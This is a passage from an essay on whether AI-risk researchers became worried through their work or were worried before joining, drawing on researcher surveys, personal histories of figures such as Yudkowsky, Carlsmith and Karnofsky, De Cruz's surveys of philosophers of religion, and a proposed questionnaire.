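If studying the danger makes people worried, those who have studied it more should be more worried. In the 2023 survey, they were slightly more worried. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little. A reanalysis of the 2022 edition, done to help recruit safety researchers, also found that people who had thought more about advanced AI were more likely to put the danger at 5% or higher. But on the 2023 question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the median was 5% whether people had thought a lot or a little.

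Four points is small compared with a gap of twenty. Thinking about the subject may have only a modest effect. Or the people it affected most may have since moved into alignment, so a survey of AI researchers reaches mainly those who thought hard and stayed fairly calm. Thinking about the subject "a lot", which the survey described as "enough to have my own views", may also be very different from working on the problem every day.

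Field measured exposure by asking how well people knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves. People who knew this term better were less likely to say that the risks were overstated, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. The result for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, looks more striking. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

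Some of that difference may come from the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. About 25 respondents knew the term, probably including the seven safety researchers. Their average answer was 1.29, so none of the seven can have agreed with the statement. About 4 of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. That is still well below 41%, but the survey's evidence about familiarity outside the field depends mostly on the answers of about 18 people.

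Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, sceptics who read more should become more worried. But the correlation would look the same if people who were already worried had gone and learned the vocabulary. Few people look up "instrumental convergence" unless they already find the subject interesting or alarming. (Field also gave respondents a randomly chosen passage to read, which is a better test of influence, and found no clear effect.)

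Invented numbers show how completely the two explanations can overlap. Suppose a survey of 1,000 AI researchers produces this result:

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have read a lot about AI risk | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Have read little | 80 | 640 | 11% |

In one history that could produce this table, nobody changed their mind. From the start, 200 of the researchers were worried and 800 were not. The worried researchers were curious about the danger, so 60% of them read a lot about it, compared with 20% of the others. In another history, 11% of the researchers were worried at first. A random 280 of the researchers then read a lot, perhaps for a required course, and about 89 of those readers became worried as a result. Both histories produce the same four numbers, so no calculation from the table can distinguish them.

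More precise data wouldn't help if it were all collected on the same date. If worry rises steadily with each additional book people have read, each book may persuade them a little, or the most worried people may read the most books. Grace and colleagues said of their own result that people who think about the subject a lot may do so because they are concerned.

A survey could give slightly better evidence about selection by asking how people first came across the arguments. Someone who met them in a compulsory course had less choice than someone who went looking for them. If worry rose just as steeply with exposure among people who had little choice, selection would be a less convincing explanation. The published results include no such breakdown.

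### Experience, year of entry and the passage of time

Surveys can also compare newcomers with veterans. The reanalysis of the 2022 data found that AI researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried than those with more experience. The 2023 survey showed a similar pattern. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 54% of those with at least five years in their current field, 51% of those with at least ten, and 48% of those with at least twenty. The pattern was weaker when Grace and colleagues sorted people by the year they had started their PhD. Of those who had started by 2013, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to such an outcome, compared with 55% of those who had started by 2003.

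Breakdowns by group aren't very stable. In the 2022 data, researchers who attended university in North America seemed more worried than those who studied in Asia, but in 2023 those educated in Asia had the higher median on the extinction questions, 10% compared with 5%. Only about 150 people answered each of those questions in 2022, so any subgroup was small.

Experience here also means experience of AI research in general. To find out whether alignment work makes people worried, one would have to sort alignment researchers by their years in alignment, and none of these surveys published that. But even a large survey of the field that did so would face a problem of arithmetic:

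calendar year = year of entry + years in the field

In a survey taken in 2026, everyone with ten years in the field entered in 2016. If they differ from the 2026 newcomers, ten years of work may have changed them, or the people who joined in 2016 may have been different from the start. The survey also excludes people who joined in 2016 and have since left, so the difference may partly reflect who stayed.

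Suppose that each year in the field adds *a* points to a person's p(doom), that each year's entrants arrive *b* points more worried than the previous year's, and that outside events add *c* points a year to everyone's. Someone with one more year of experience than a colleague also entered one year earlier, so in a single survey their p(doom) will differ from the colleague's by *a* − *b*. The *c* cancels out because both answer at the same time.

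Comparing newcomers with veterans in a single survey can hide a large effect of the work. Suppose the 2016 entrants estimated the risk at 15% when they arrived, each later year's entrants started 1 point higher, and everyone's estimate rose 1 point for each year of work. In 2026, veterans and newcomers would all be at 25%. An analyst would see no relationship between experience and worry and might conclude that the work has no effect on worry, although it had added 10 points to the veterans' estimates.

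Repeating the survey helps, but not enough to determine *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose that by 2031 the 2016 entrants have risen to 30%, and that the newcomers of 2031 also arrive at 30%. Following the same entrants over time gives *a* + *c* = 1 point a year, and comparing newcomers with earlier newcomers gives *b* + *c* = 1 point a year. The difference between those results is *a* − *b*, which the first survey already gave, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. The work may make people more worried while each group of entrants also arrives more worried than the last (*a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0), but the numbers fit equally well if neither is true and news about AI makes everyone, inside the field and out, 1 point more worried every year (*a* = 0, *b* = 0, *c* = 1).

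The only way to resolve this is to use information from outside the equations. If worry jumped in a particular year among both newcomers and veterans, an event probably caused it, because experience builds up gradually. An analyst could also estimate *c* from machine-learning researchers, but that assumes parallel trends, which may not hold because alignment researchers probably follow AI news more closely. If worried people keep leaving machine learning for alignment, the estimate will also be too low.

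The belief-change term in the previous section's identity includes the effects of both the work and the news, so using the identity doesn't require separating them. But it does require knowing what people believed when they entered the field, and someone who starts surveying in 2026 can learn that about earlier entrants only from old records or the entrants' memories.

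## Reading researchers' accounts of how their views changed

Some people who work on AI risk wrote about it long before they reached their present views, and a few later published accounts of how their views changed. Comparing a person's early writing with the later account can show whether the worry came before or after the work. But these people aren't a random sample, so the comparison can't tell us how common each order is.

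A reader who wants to compare several histories has to take the same notes on each, using one definition of entry, such as the first paid position or its nearest equivalent. The notes should record what the person believed when they first met the arguments, when they entered, and now, in their own words and with any number and deadline they gave. Where there is no record, the reader should leave a blank, even if the answer seems obvious. For each change, the notes should give the person's stated reason, which is usually an argument, progress in AI, or the views of colleagues and experts. They should also say whether a document from the time supports the earlier belief or only the person's memory does. It helps to look for the old documents before reading the later account, because someone who already knows how the person's views changed tends to see signs of that change in what they wrote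 earlier.

The notes also need to include what each belief was about, because someone can think AI is dangerous and still reject a well-known argument for the danger, or accept the argument but doubt that anyone can do useful work on reducing the danger.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are probably the most famous people to have become worried about AI, but they made their careers building it, so their histories can't show how alignment work affects people's views.

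### Becoming more worried after entry

In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superintelligence as soon as they could. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an AI that would redesign itself until it was smarter than any human. He set a target date of 2010 and thought 2005 would be better. He was already worried about extinction, but he expected nanotechnology to cause it and wanted the AI to arrive first. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. If that was when he entered the field, he entered it believing that AI was humanity's best protection.

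In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. Until then he had thought he could argue his way past the risk of a fundamental mistake. Now he saw that even the best available project, with excellent arguments for going ahead, could still kill everyone. He credited his own insight about optimisation and mentioned no new AI result or colleague who had persuaded him.

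The old plan confirms the first half of this story. The second half is harder to check, because he had already begun to move towards his later view. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his design for a benevolent AI, asked whether an AI's actions would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", so he was thinking about hostile AI at least several months before the change he describes. This is consistent with his 2008 account, in which he says he had acknowledged the problem without emotionally believing that he could fail. That may well be true, but a design document can't show when he began to feel that the danger was real. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader quoted something Yudkowsky had written on 9 December 2002 and couldn't tell whether it came before or after the change.

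Later summaries can omit the change. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, says that Yudkowsky founded the institute with the mission of building safe advanced AI. Someone relying on that sentence might record him as worried about AI from the start. The 1999 plan suggests otherwise, because it proposed an institute that would fund a prototype and help bring about a superintelligence.

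Yudkowsky has remained pessimistic. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical essay, quotes online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The quoted material argues that an AI capable of solving alignment would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that researchers would be very unlikely to tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

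Yudkowsky is a clear example of someone whose views changed after he entered the field. Pressure from colleagues probably doesn't explain the change, because the field hardly existed in 2002. For the same reason, he is a poor guide to what happens to people who join today, when the field's members already worry, partly because of what he wrote.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a more precise record. He joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, full-time at the beginning of 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its priorities. In his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, released in April 2021, he broke the case for catastrophe into six premises and gave a "highly-unstable" estimate of about 5% that all six would be true by 2070. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

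Carlsmith gave both numbers at the time, so this change doesn't depend on memory. But he published the first one more than two years after he started the job, and there seems to be no number from 2019. If his estimate was 1% when he started, most of the change came before he published anything, but if it was 10%, he became less worried and then more worried again. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalled only that he had hoped for a chance to work out what he thought about AI. His note of May 2022 gives no reason for the increase. AI was improving quickly at the time, but attributing the increase to that would be the reader's inference.

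Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025 has a better baseline, because he wrote before he started that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there. He also discussed the risk that the company would distort his views, since people absorb a good deal from those around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently, but he didn't rule out moving towards his new colleagues' opinions, because he might learn something from them. In his case, conformity would make him less worried. If he does become less worried, outsiders still won't know whether he found better evidence or got used to the company.

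### Changing before entry, or after it

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had taken the danger of AI seriously for years before he made it a major priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016, the documents show. He can look like a sceptic who converted because he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. But in a June 2010 post, he said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off (GiveWell, 2010). He just didn't think the institute was a good place to give money. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) released, Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute, conceded that it was hard to say how much tools for safer AI would be worth so far in advance, and Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

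Karnofsky's critique of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was in some ways more alarming than the institute's own case. He imagined that the institute had built an AI it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the reasoning. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched it on. The post criticized the institute for neglecting a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that would display the best action it found, as Google Maps displays a route, rather than take that action itself, as an "agent" would. It also called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

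So he mainly changed his opinion of the institute's arguments and of the people who ignored them. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains why. In 2012 he assumed that any important topic had experts, and that if they didn't endorse the institute's arguments, they probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

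Then, in 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how advanced AI could escape human control. Karnofsky thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. The objections Karnofsky saw didn't convince him, and no AI researcher used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that there were no strong objections left unstated.

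He also mentioned several smaller influences. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning made him think agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions. The institute had become better run. He had also come to think more highly of the effective altruism community, which made him more willing to believe its arguments.

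The last of these influences is the kind that worries outsiders, but his main reason was that he had wrongly predicted how experts would respond to the arguments. That is evidence, though weaker than a direct test of the arguments, since experts can fail to refute something because they have never thought about it. He reported that many of the book's points were new to AI researchers.

Karnofsky announced the new priority in 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If he entered the field then, nearly all of the change in his views came before he entered. A survey of that year's entrants would have counted him as a worried person choosing the work, although he had been thinking about the subject on and off for nine years. But Open Philanthropy had begun a small investigation of AI risk in January 2014. If he entered then, the book and the conference both came afterwards,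 and he is someone whose work changed his mind.

In July 2025, by then at Anthropic, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he saw roughly a 50% chance of things going well even if humanity stays reckless. His 2012 figure of 90% was about what would happen if one particular group switched on one particular kind of AI, so comparing the two doesn't show that he had become less worried.

### Becoming less worried, or hardly moving

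Clear records of people who worked on AI risk and became less worried are harder to find. Ben Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling. He was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, so he was well placed to hear the strongest version of the argument. The words "no longer" imply that he once found it more convincing, but he didn't say when his view changed or give a numerical estimate from before or after. He had not rejected AI risk altogether, since he still regarded AI safety as a high-priority area for research.

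A second case comes from outside the field. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* follows up a post in which a blogger explained why they were "no longer an AI doomer". The replies changed the blogger's mind about one part of the argument and made them more confident in another. The blogger became less worried after thinking about the question, but doesn't seem to have worked on it.

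The person whose views changed least is a Finnish data scientist with a master's degree in computer science, who wrote in 2022 about her attempts to form an opinion. As a student she had found talk of dangerous AI amusing. In 2021 she read *Superintelligence* and told friends in a group chat that "now I actually take AI risk way less seriously". She then read Russell's book *Human Compatible* and told them that the subject wasn't random nonsense after all, though it still seemed far from anything practical. She later took an introductory course in AI safety and still had no settled view at the end. Because she kept her messages, we can see two changes in opposite directions that roughly cancelled out, and that someone would have missed by asking her only at the beginning and the end.

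| Person | Earliest view on record | View at entry | Latest view on record | When the main change came | What they credit | Support for the earlier view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Build superintelligence by 2010 (1999) | Much the same (2000) | Very pessimistic | After entry | His own argument | Documents for 1999 and 2001, memory for 2002 |
| Karnofsky | Interested but doubtful (2007) | An outstanding cause for funders (2016) | Even odds of things going well, even if humanity is reckless (2025) | Before entry, or after it if he entered in 2014 | Experts' reactions, then AI progress and colleagues | Memory for 2007, documents from 2010 |
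| Carlsmith | About 5% by 2070 (2021) | No record (2019) | Above 10% by 2070 (2022); more worried than most at Anthropic (2025) | After entry | No reason given | Dated estimates |
| Garfinkel | Found Bostrom's argument more compelling | No record | Argument not very compelling, subject still a priority | Unclear | Arguments | Memory |
| Deep Dish blogger | "Doomer" | Apparently never entered | No longer a "doomer" | Does not apply | Arguments | Memory |
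| Finnish data scientist | Amused by the idea | Never entered | Undecided (2022) | Does not apply | Two books, in opposite directions | Memory for her student days, messages from 2021 |

Of the four people who worked on AI risk, two became more worried after they entered. Whether Karnofsky did depends on when he is counted as entering, and Garfinkel's case is unclear. The two clear cases show that some people's worry grows during the work. But the blanks under "view at entry" are a serious problem, even for these unusually well-documented people.

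### How memory changes the story

People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Karnofsky's two descriptions of his first reaction to the institute's argument differ in the way this tendency would predict. In 2012, when he was a critic of the institute, he wrote that the argument had seemed to skip important steps from the time he first heard it. In 2016, when he was about to spend a lot of money on the problem, he remembered that he had accepted several of the argument's premises and could see the basic logic. The two accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible, since he mentioned doubts in both and said that for years he had felt unqualified to judge.

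He introduced his memories with "as I recall", looked for the documents that best represented his old views, and found that his few public statements from before 2011 were broadly consistent with them, though vaguer. His 2010 post does fit the account he gave in 2016. Most people have never written anything their memories could be checked against.

Suppose a researcher had a p(doom) of 10% when she joined, the same as the comparison group, and is now at 30% while the comparison group is still at 10%. The 20-point gap is due entirely to her change in belief, and none of it to selection. If her memory has drifted halfway towards her present view, she will say that she joined at 20%. A reader of her account would then attribute 10 points to selection and 10 to belief change. Errors like this make a field look as though it recruited people who were already worried.

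The same researcher could also make the opposite error. If she thinks of herself as a former sceptic, she may remember joining at 2%, and her belief change will look like 28 points. Yudkowsky's account is somewhat similar. In an essay from a series called "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", he remembers that "everything fell into place at once". He also says on his website that he considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". But his old documents suggest a more gradual change, in which he first wanted superintelligence quickly, then tried to make it benevolent, and only later concluded that he didn't know how.

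### Whose stories get told

A change of mind makes a better story than a steady opinion. If a former sceptic says the arguments convinced them, readers may also take this as a sign that the arguments are strong. People who want to spread a view therefore have a reason to publish such stories, which may still be entirely true. Funders have their own reasons to explain themselves. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, introduced his account by saying that philanthropy depends on many judgment calls.

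Suppose 40 of 100 alignment researchers have become more worried since they joined, 10 have become less worried, and 50 haven't changed. If ten people from the first group write about it, one from the second, and two from the third, then ten of the 13 published accounts (77%) will describe growing worry, even though only 40% of the researchers became more worried.

Stories of declining worry may not attract less interest. The Deep Dish post drew hundreds of responses, which the blogger called fairly unusual. The accounts most likely to be missing may be those of people whose views never changed, and of people who looked into the subject and then dropped it. The opinion of one person who dropped it, an algorithms researcher, is on record only because his friend, the Finnish data scientist, wrote it down. He read both *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, thought the first was "a bit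 nuts" and the second was the work of a sensible man, and decided to stay out of it altogether.

She also noticed that she had started to speak differently around people who worried about AI. In course discussions she used the right vocabulary and talked about the problem as something "we" should work on, and afterwards felt relieved that nobody had noticed. While talking this way, she found it hard to reach her own intuitions or revise them. Someone who interviewed her during the course might have concluded that she had been persuaded.

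### Collections of entry stories

Collections of such stories are of limited help. One describes how eleven AI safety researchers came to the field. One of them began reading about existential risk around 2003 and chose his university courses with it in mind. Another was already working on machine learning at IBM when he attended the big AI conferences and gradually became worried that researchers were moving fast without thinking about the long-term effects. Both men were worried before they began safety work, but the second had already worked on the technology. The sketches are mostly about degrees, jobs and reading, and none gives a p(doom) for any date. The compilers also warned that all eleven were still around to interview, so the collection leaves out people who had left the field.

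McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was, but his standard questions didn't cover how they reached their views, so the interviews could fill in only the "latest view" column of the table. Everyone he approached already accepted the risk to some extent, and nobody from MIRI was available. He cautioned that some people might have changed their minds in the few months between the interview and publication. By comparison, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky look back over six to nine years in their accounts.

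The Finnish data scientist asked a few people around her what they had read before they became convinced that AI risk was important. The most common answer was roughly "I always knew it was important and interesting", which was why they had started to read. This may be the best description of selection in any of these accounts, but people who had forgotten that they were ever unsure would say the same thing.

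She then used the course's discussion group to find people who had worked in machine learning before they took an interest in AI safety. Three people fitted, and all three said that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. After she published this, a reader who had answered her questions objected that they hadn't mentioned the book. She replied that she hadn't counted this reader because she had understood that their interest in AI safety came first. She hadn't known that the reader had some academic experience of AI. Including them might have made the result three out of four.

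So she hadn't misreported anyone, but her striking result depended on a judgment about which interest came first in one person's life. It also depended on her choice of group, because everyone in it had signed up for a course on AI safety, and readers put off by the book were unlikely to be there. She was an exception, since the book had made her less worried.

People may remember a change of mind correctly without knowing what caused it. In Clifford's *Thread*, people who had taken the same introductory course discussed its effect on them. One had become much more motivated to work on AI safety while taking it, but found it hard to separate the effect of the course from that of recent events. Another had hoped for more arguments for and against the risk, got few, and hadn't changed their mind much. If someone can't identify the cause so soon afterwards, their explanation ten years later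 deserves less weight than their old notes. A questionnaire about a whole profession's past beliefs would at least reach people who have no story to tell, though it would still rely on their memories.

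## Surveying a profession about its past beliefs: philosophers of religion

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking alignment researchers what they believed before they joined the field. But the philosopher Helen De Cruz ran a similar survey of philosophers of religion, who study questions such as whether God exists. Most of them believe in God and most other philosophers don't, so outsiders similarly wonder whether the arguments persuaded them or whether believers chose the subject.

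In late 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments to take a survey, and 931 completed it (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014). Only 14.6% accepted theism or leaned towards it. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) reports that the share was 72.3% among the 47 philosophers of religion and 11.6% among everyone else. The link between theism and philosophy of religion was the strongest that Bourget and Chalmers found between any view and any specialism.

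Herd argued that outsiders should trust alignment researchers because they have spent the most time on the question. By the same reasoning, an atheist should be troubled that most people who have spent their careers on arguments about God believe in him.

### What De Cruz asked

De Cruz advertised her survey on a philosophy mailing list and on philosophy blogs, and invited only academic philosophers of religion, from graduate students upwards. Of the 150 who took part, she analysed the 139 who answered all or nearly all of the main questions. Their average age was 43, 83% were men, and 30% worked at religious institutions. Nobody knows how many people saw the advertisement, so the response rate can't be calculated. Philosophers who had changed their religious views may have been keener than others to write about it.

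The main questions were open-ended, with no length limit. De Cruz asked respondents what had led them to specialise in philosophy of religion, and whether their religious beliefs had changed, especially since they became philosophers. Two postgraduates, one in philosophy and one in theology, sorted the answers into categories without seeing anyone's age, gender or country. Their agreement was 0.78 for the reasons and 0.74 for the changes of belief, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements in person.

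Fifty people (36%) said they specialised because of their own religious identity or experience, which was the most common reason. Philosophical interest came next with 46 (33%), followed by education with 28 (20%) and an interest in religion as part of culture, history or society with 20 (14%). Fifteen people mentioned a religious upbringing. Ten people, all Christians, wanted to spread or defend their faith. People could give more than one reason, and 44% mentioned upbringing, identity or both.

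Some of that 44% were atheists, so the figure isn't the share who chose the subject because they believed in God. One professor had been a committed Christian as a child and lost the last of her faith during an introductory philosophy course. She thought she had been trying ever since to understand what had happened to her. De Cruz suggests that the field attracts people who find religion important, and that such people are more likely to have a religious background. Alignment may similarly attract people who find AI risk absorbing, whether or not they think a catastrophe is likely.

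People may also not know why they chose their work. De Cruz points out that philosophers like to think of themselves as guided by argument, so they probably play down influences such as upbringing. Alignment researchers have much the same reason to play down such influences.

The coders put each person's history into one category:

| How their religious beliefs had changed | People | Share of 139 |
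|---|---|---|
| Some other pattern, often complicated | 33 | 23.7% |
| Little or no change | 25 | 18.0% |
| Better grounded or more sophisticated | 23 | 16.5% |
| Less extreme or dogmatic | 22 | 15.8% |
| From belief to non-belief or agnosticism | 17 | 12.2% |
| From non-belief or agnosticism to belief | 13 | 9.4% |
| From one religious view to another | 5 | 3.6% |

Many of these people changed in ways that a yes-or-no question about God would miss. The same could happen with AI risk. A researcher might arrive with a p(doom) of 20% that she picked up from a friend, and still give 20% five years later, but for reasons she has worked out herself.

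De Cruz notes that only 18% reported little or no change, and takes this as a sign that prejudice is less of a problem in the field than critics assume. This is only partly convincing, because someone who had just become better at defending what they always believed would count as "better grounded".

Some people credited arguments for changing their minds, but they changed them in opposite directions. One man lost his belief in God after reading David Hume's *Dialogues* in his second year at university. Another person started as an atheist, looked into many arguments on both sides, and found that the case for God seemed stronger. They can't both be right, so a sincere report that arguments changed someone's mind doesn't show that the arguments were good.

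### Which way did they move?

De Cruz also reports some of the past beliefs of the 118 respondents who are now theists, atheists or agnostics. Of the 85 theists, 11 used to be atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 used to be believers. The table below follows from those counts if everyone else started on the side they are on now, though it does not appear in her paper.

| | Believers now | Non-believers now | Total before |
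|---|---|---|---|
| Believers before | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Non-believers before | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total now | 85 | 33 | 118 |

De Cruz grouped people by what they believe now. Of the non-believers, 36% had once believed, while 13% of the theists had once been non-believers. (She gives the first figure as 33%, but 12 of 33 is 36%.) The difference is statistically significant, and a reader could easily conclude from it that philosophy of religion tends to destroy faith.

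Grouping the same people by what they believed before gives the opposite impression, that studying the subject leads people to believe. Of those who started as non-believers, 34% gained a belief (11 of 32), while 14% of those who started as believers lost theirs (12 of 86). But almost as many people gained a belief as lost one, and the percentages differ because more people started as believers.

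The percentages point in opposite directions because believers far outnumber non-believers at both dates, so a dozen people are a small share of the believers but a large share of the non-believers. Which percentage is useful depends on the question. A student who wants to know how likely she is to change sides needs the figures for people who started where she is. Someone wondering whether an atheist philosopher of religion used to believe needs the figures for today's atheists. To find out whether changes of mind explain why the field has so many theists, one has to compare the totals, which went from 86 to 85.

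The same thing could happen in a survey of alignment researchers. Suppose 80 of them joined worried and 20 joined unworried, and ten people from each group then changed their minds. Half of the unworried would have become worried and only one in eight of the worried would have stopped worrying, but the field would still have 80 worried researchers and 20 unworried ones. Quoting only the first figure would make the work look very persuasive to people who joined unworried.

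Belief change in the identity from earlier is a net figure, so opposite movements cancel out. A survey should therefore also report gross change, the average distance people moved regardless of direction. If half the field raises its estimates by 10 points and the other half lowers theirs by 10, the net change is zero and the gross change is 10 points. An outsider might find that reassuring, since it would suggest that people in the field do change their minds. However, random memory errors inflate gross change. If nobody has moved, but half the field remembers their old estimates as 10 points too high and the other half as 10 points too low, the survey will still show a gross change of 10 points and a net change of zero.

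The 86 in the table is approximate. One professor went from agnosticism to atheism and back, briefly converted to a broad theism, and later settled on a form of atheism. He probably counts as someone who never believed. If the table misplaces even a few people with histories like his, there could have been net movement in either direction.

The survey also missed people who had left the field. A philosopher who lost her faith, and with it her interest in religion, might have moved to philosophy of language and never seen the advertisement. If that happens often, the 14% figure understates how many believers lose their faith while studying the subject.

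### What the other philosophers used to believe

About 73% of the 118 (86 people) started as believers, while 11.6% of other philosophers were believers when surveyed in 2009. De Cruz's 2018 study doesn't cover what those other philosophers believed when they were young, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that selection accounts for the whole gap.

Suppose half of the other philosophers once believed in God. Then the philosophers of religion would have started only 23 points ahead. Their share of believers hardly changed, while the share among other philosophers would have fallen by about 38 points, which would account for most of the 60-point gap. This is general drift in the identity, and a survey of the specialists alone can't detect it.

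The interpretation also depends on what "before" means, and De Cruz set no starting date. Those who lost their belief often did so as undergraduates. If entry into the field means the start of graduate school, many of them were already non-believers when they entered, so the profession could not have caused the change.

An earlier survey by De Cruz, in *Religious disagreement*, helps with both problems. In late 2014 she asked 518 philosophers of all kinds whether their religious outlook had changed substantially since graduate school. Of the philosophers of religion, 60.5% were theists, compared with 15% of the others. Only 17.6% of all respondents reported a substantial change, so De Cruz concluded that the high share of theists probably resulted from self-selection.

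The 17.6% doesn't quite prove this, because more than three quarters of the respondents worked on other subjects, and the specialists may have changed more often. But her other figures limit how much they can have changed. There were about 72 theists among the 119 philosophers of religion, and about 32 theists in the whole survey reported a substantial change. Even if all 32 were philosophers of religion who had become theists since graduate school, the other 40 were theists already, and they make up 34% of the specialists. Among the other philosophers, the share who were theists in graduate school can't have been higher than about 30%, even if every non-theist who reported a change was one of them and had lost a belief in God. (This assumes a misprint in the paper, which says that 75.9% of agnostics had changed. That doesn't fit the overall figure of 17.6%, but 25.9% does.)

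If people remembered correctly, the specialists who stayed were already more religious in graduate school, even on the assumptions least favourable to selection. Many of the reported changes weren't conversions (one person had gone from being a "militant atheist" to "just an atheist"), so the real difference was probably much larger.

People's old survey answers are better evidence of what they used to believe than their memories are. When Bourget and Chalmers repeated their 2009 survey in 2020, they could compare some people's answers from both years. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, publishes this comparison and one of whoever worked in the same departments at each date. If a view became more common in those departments but not among the people who answered twice, that is probably because different people now work there. But only 47 philosophers of religion took the 2009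 survey, so few can have answered both times.

### A questionnaire for alignment researchers

Existing surveys of alignment researchers leave out most of what such a study would need. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 researchers the company recruited in 2024, almost entirely through posts on two online forums. AE Studio asked about their background, time in the field, personality, moral values and current views, and had them predict their community's views. They could also write about what the field neglects and what a typical alignment researcher is like. But AE Studio doesn't report asking about their past beliefs. It also aimed the survey at people working in the field, so it probably missed most of those who had left.

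Only about 40% of these researchers had been involved for two years or more. If asked what they believed when they entered, most would have been recalling the fairly recent past, which should make the question easier to answer.

Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research events, came closer to the question when it surveyed 70 people about their attitudes to the arguments for AI risk. It summed up the survey as "what converted you". It offered to share the anonymised results privately but doesn't seem to have published them. Depending on the exact wording, people who were always worried, or who heard the arguments and weren't convinced, may find such a question hard to answer.

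A better questionnaire would go to current and former alignment researchers and to a sample of machine-learning researchers outside the field. It could contain these items:

1. "When did you first take a paid position or start a fellowship in alignment? If it is no longer your main work, when did you stop?" Researchers who never entered would instead get a date drawn at random from the entrants' dates, so that both groups have to think back equally far.
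2. "What were you working on that month, where were you living, and what had you read about AI risk?" This is mainly to help people recall the period before they have to recall a belief.
3. "At that time, how likely did you think it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, by 2100?" People should be able to give a range or say that they had no view. Otherwise, someone who had never thought about it in terms of probability would have to make up a number.
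4. "How likely do you think it is now?" Half of the respondents, chosen at random, should get this before item 2. Present opinions can colour memories, and comparing the two halves would show whether the order of the questions makes this worse.
5. "Did you write down an estimate at the time?" People who did should look it up only after answering item 3. The difference between the record and the memory gives some idea of how far to trust everyone else's memory.
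6. "What are the highest and lowest estimates you have held since then, and when did you hold them?" One of De Cruz's respondents went through a crisis of faith that lasted about three years and then returned to Christianity. Questions about only the start and the end would have missed it.
7. "When and how did you first come across the arguments, and what did you think of the risk just before that?" With this, an analyst can redo the calculation using an earlier date of entry.
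8. "Why did you start working on alignment? Would you have done so if you had thought the risk was below 1%?" The second part helps to separate people who came because they were worried from those who came for the research or the job.
9. "Has your estimate gone up, gone down or stayed about the same, and why?" People should answer in their own words before they see a list of possible reasons, and the list should include the opinions of colleagues. In De Cruz's 2014 survey, one philosopher admitted to having become more sceptical about religion "not for any good reason. Mainly because of who my peers are."
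10. "When you joined, what did you think a typical alignment researcher believed about the risk?" AE Studio found that most alignment researchers didn't expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did. A newcomer who wanted to fit in might therefore move towards a view that most of her colleagues don't hold.
11. "Are your main reasons for your estimate the same as when you joined?" This would find people whose number has stayed the same while their reasons have changed.

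At least two coders should sort the written answers without seeing anyone's estimates. AE Studio had a language model summarise its free-text answers, partly because the company had strong opinions about the questions. A model could sort these answers, but someone would still need to check how often it agreed with a second coder.

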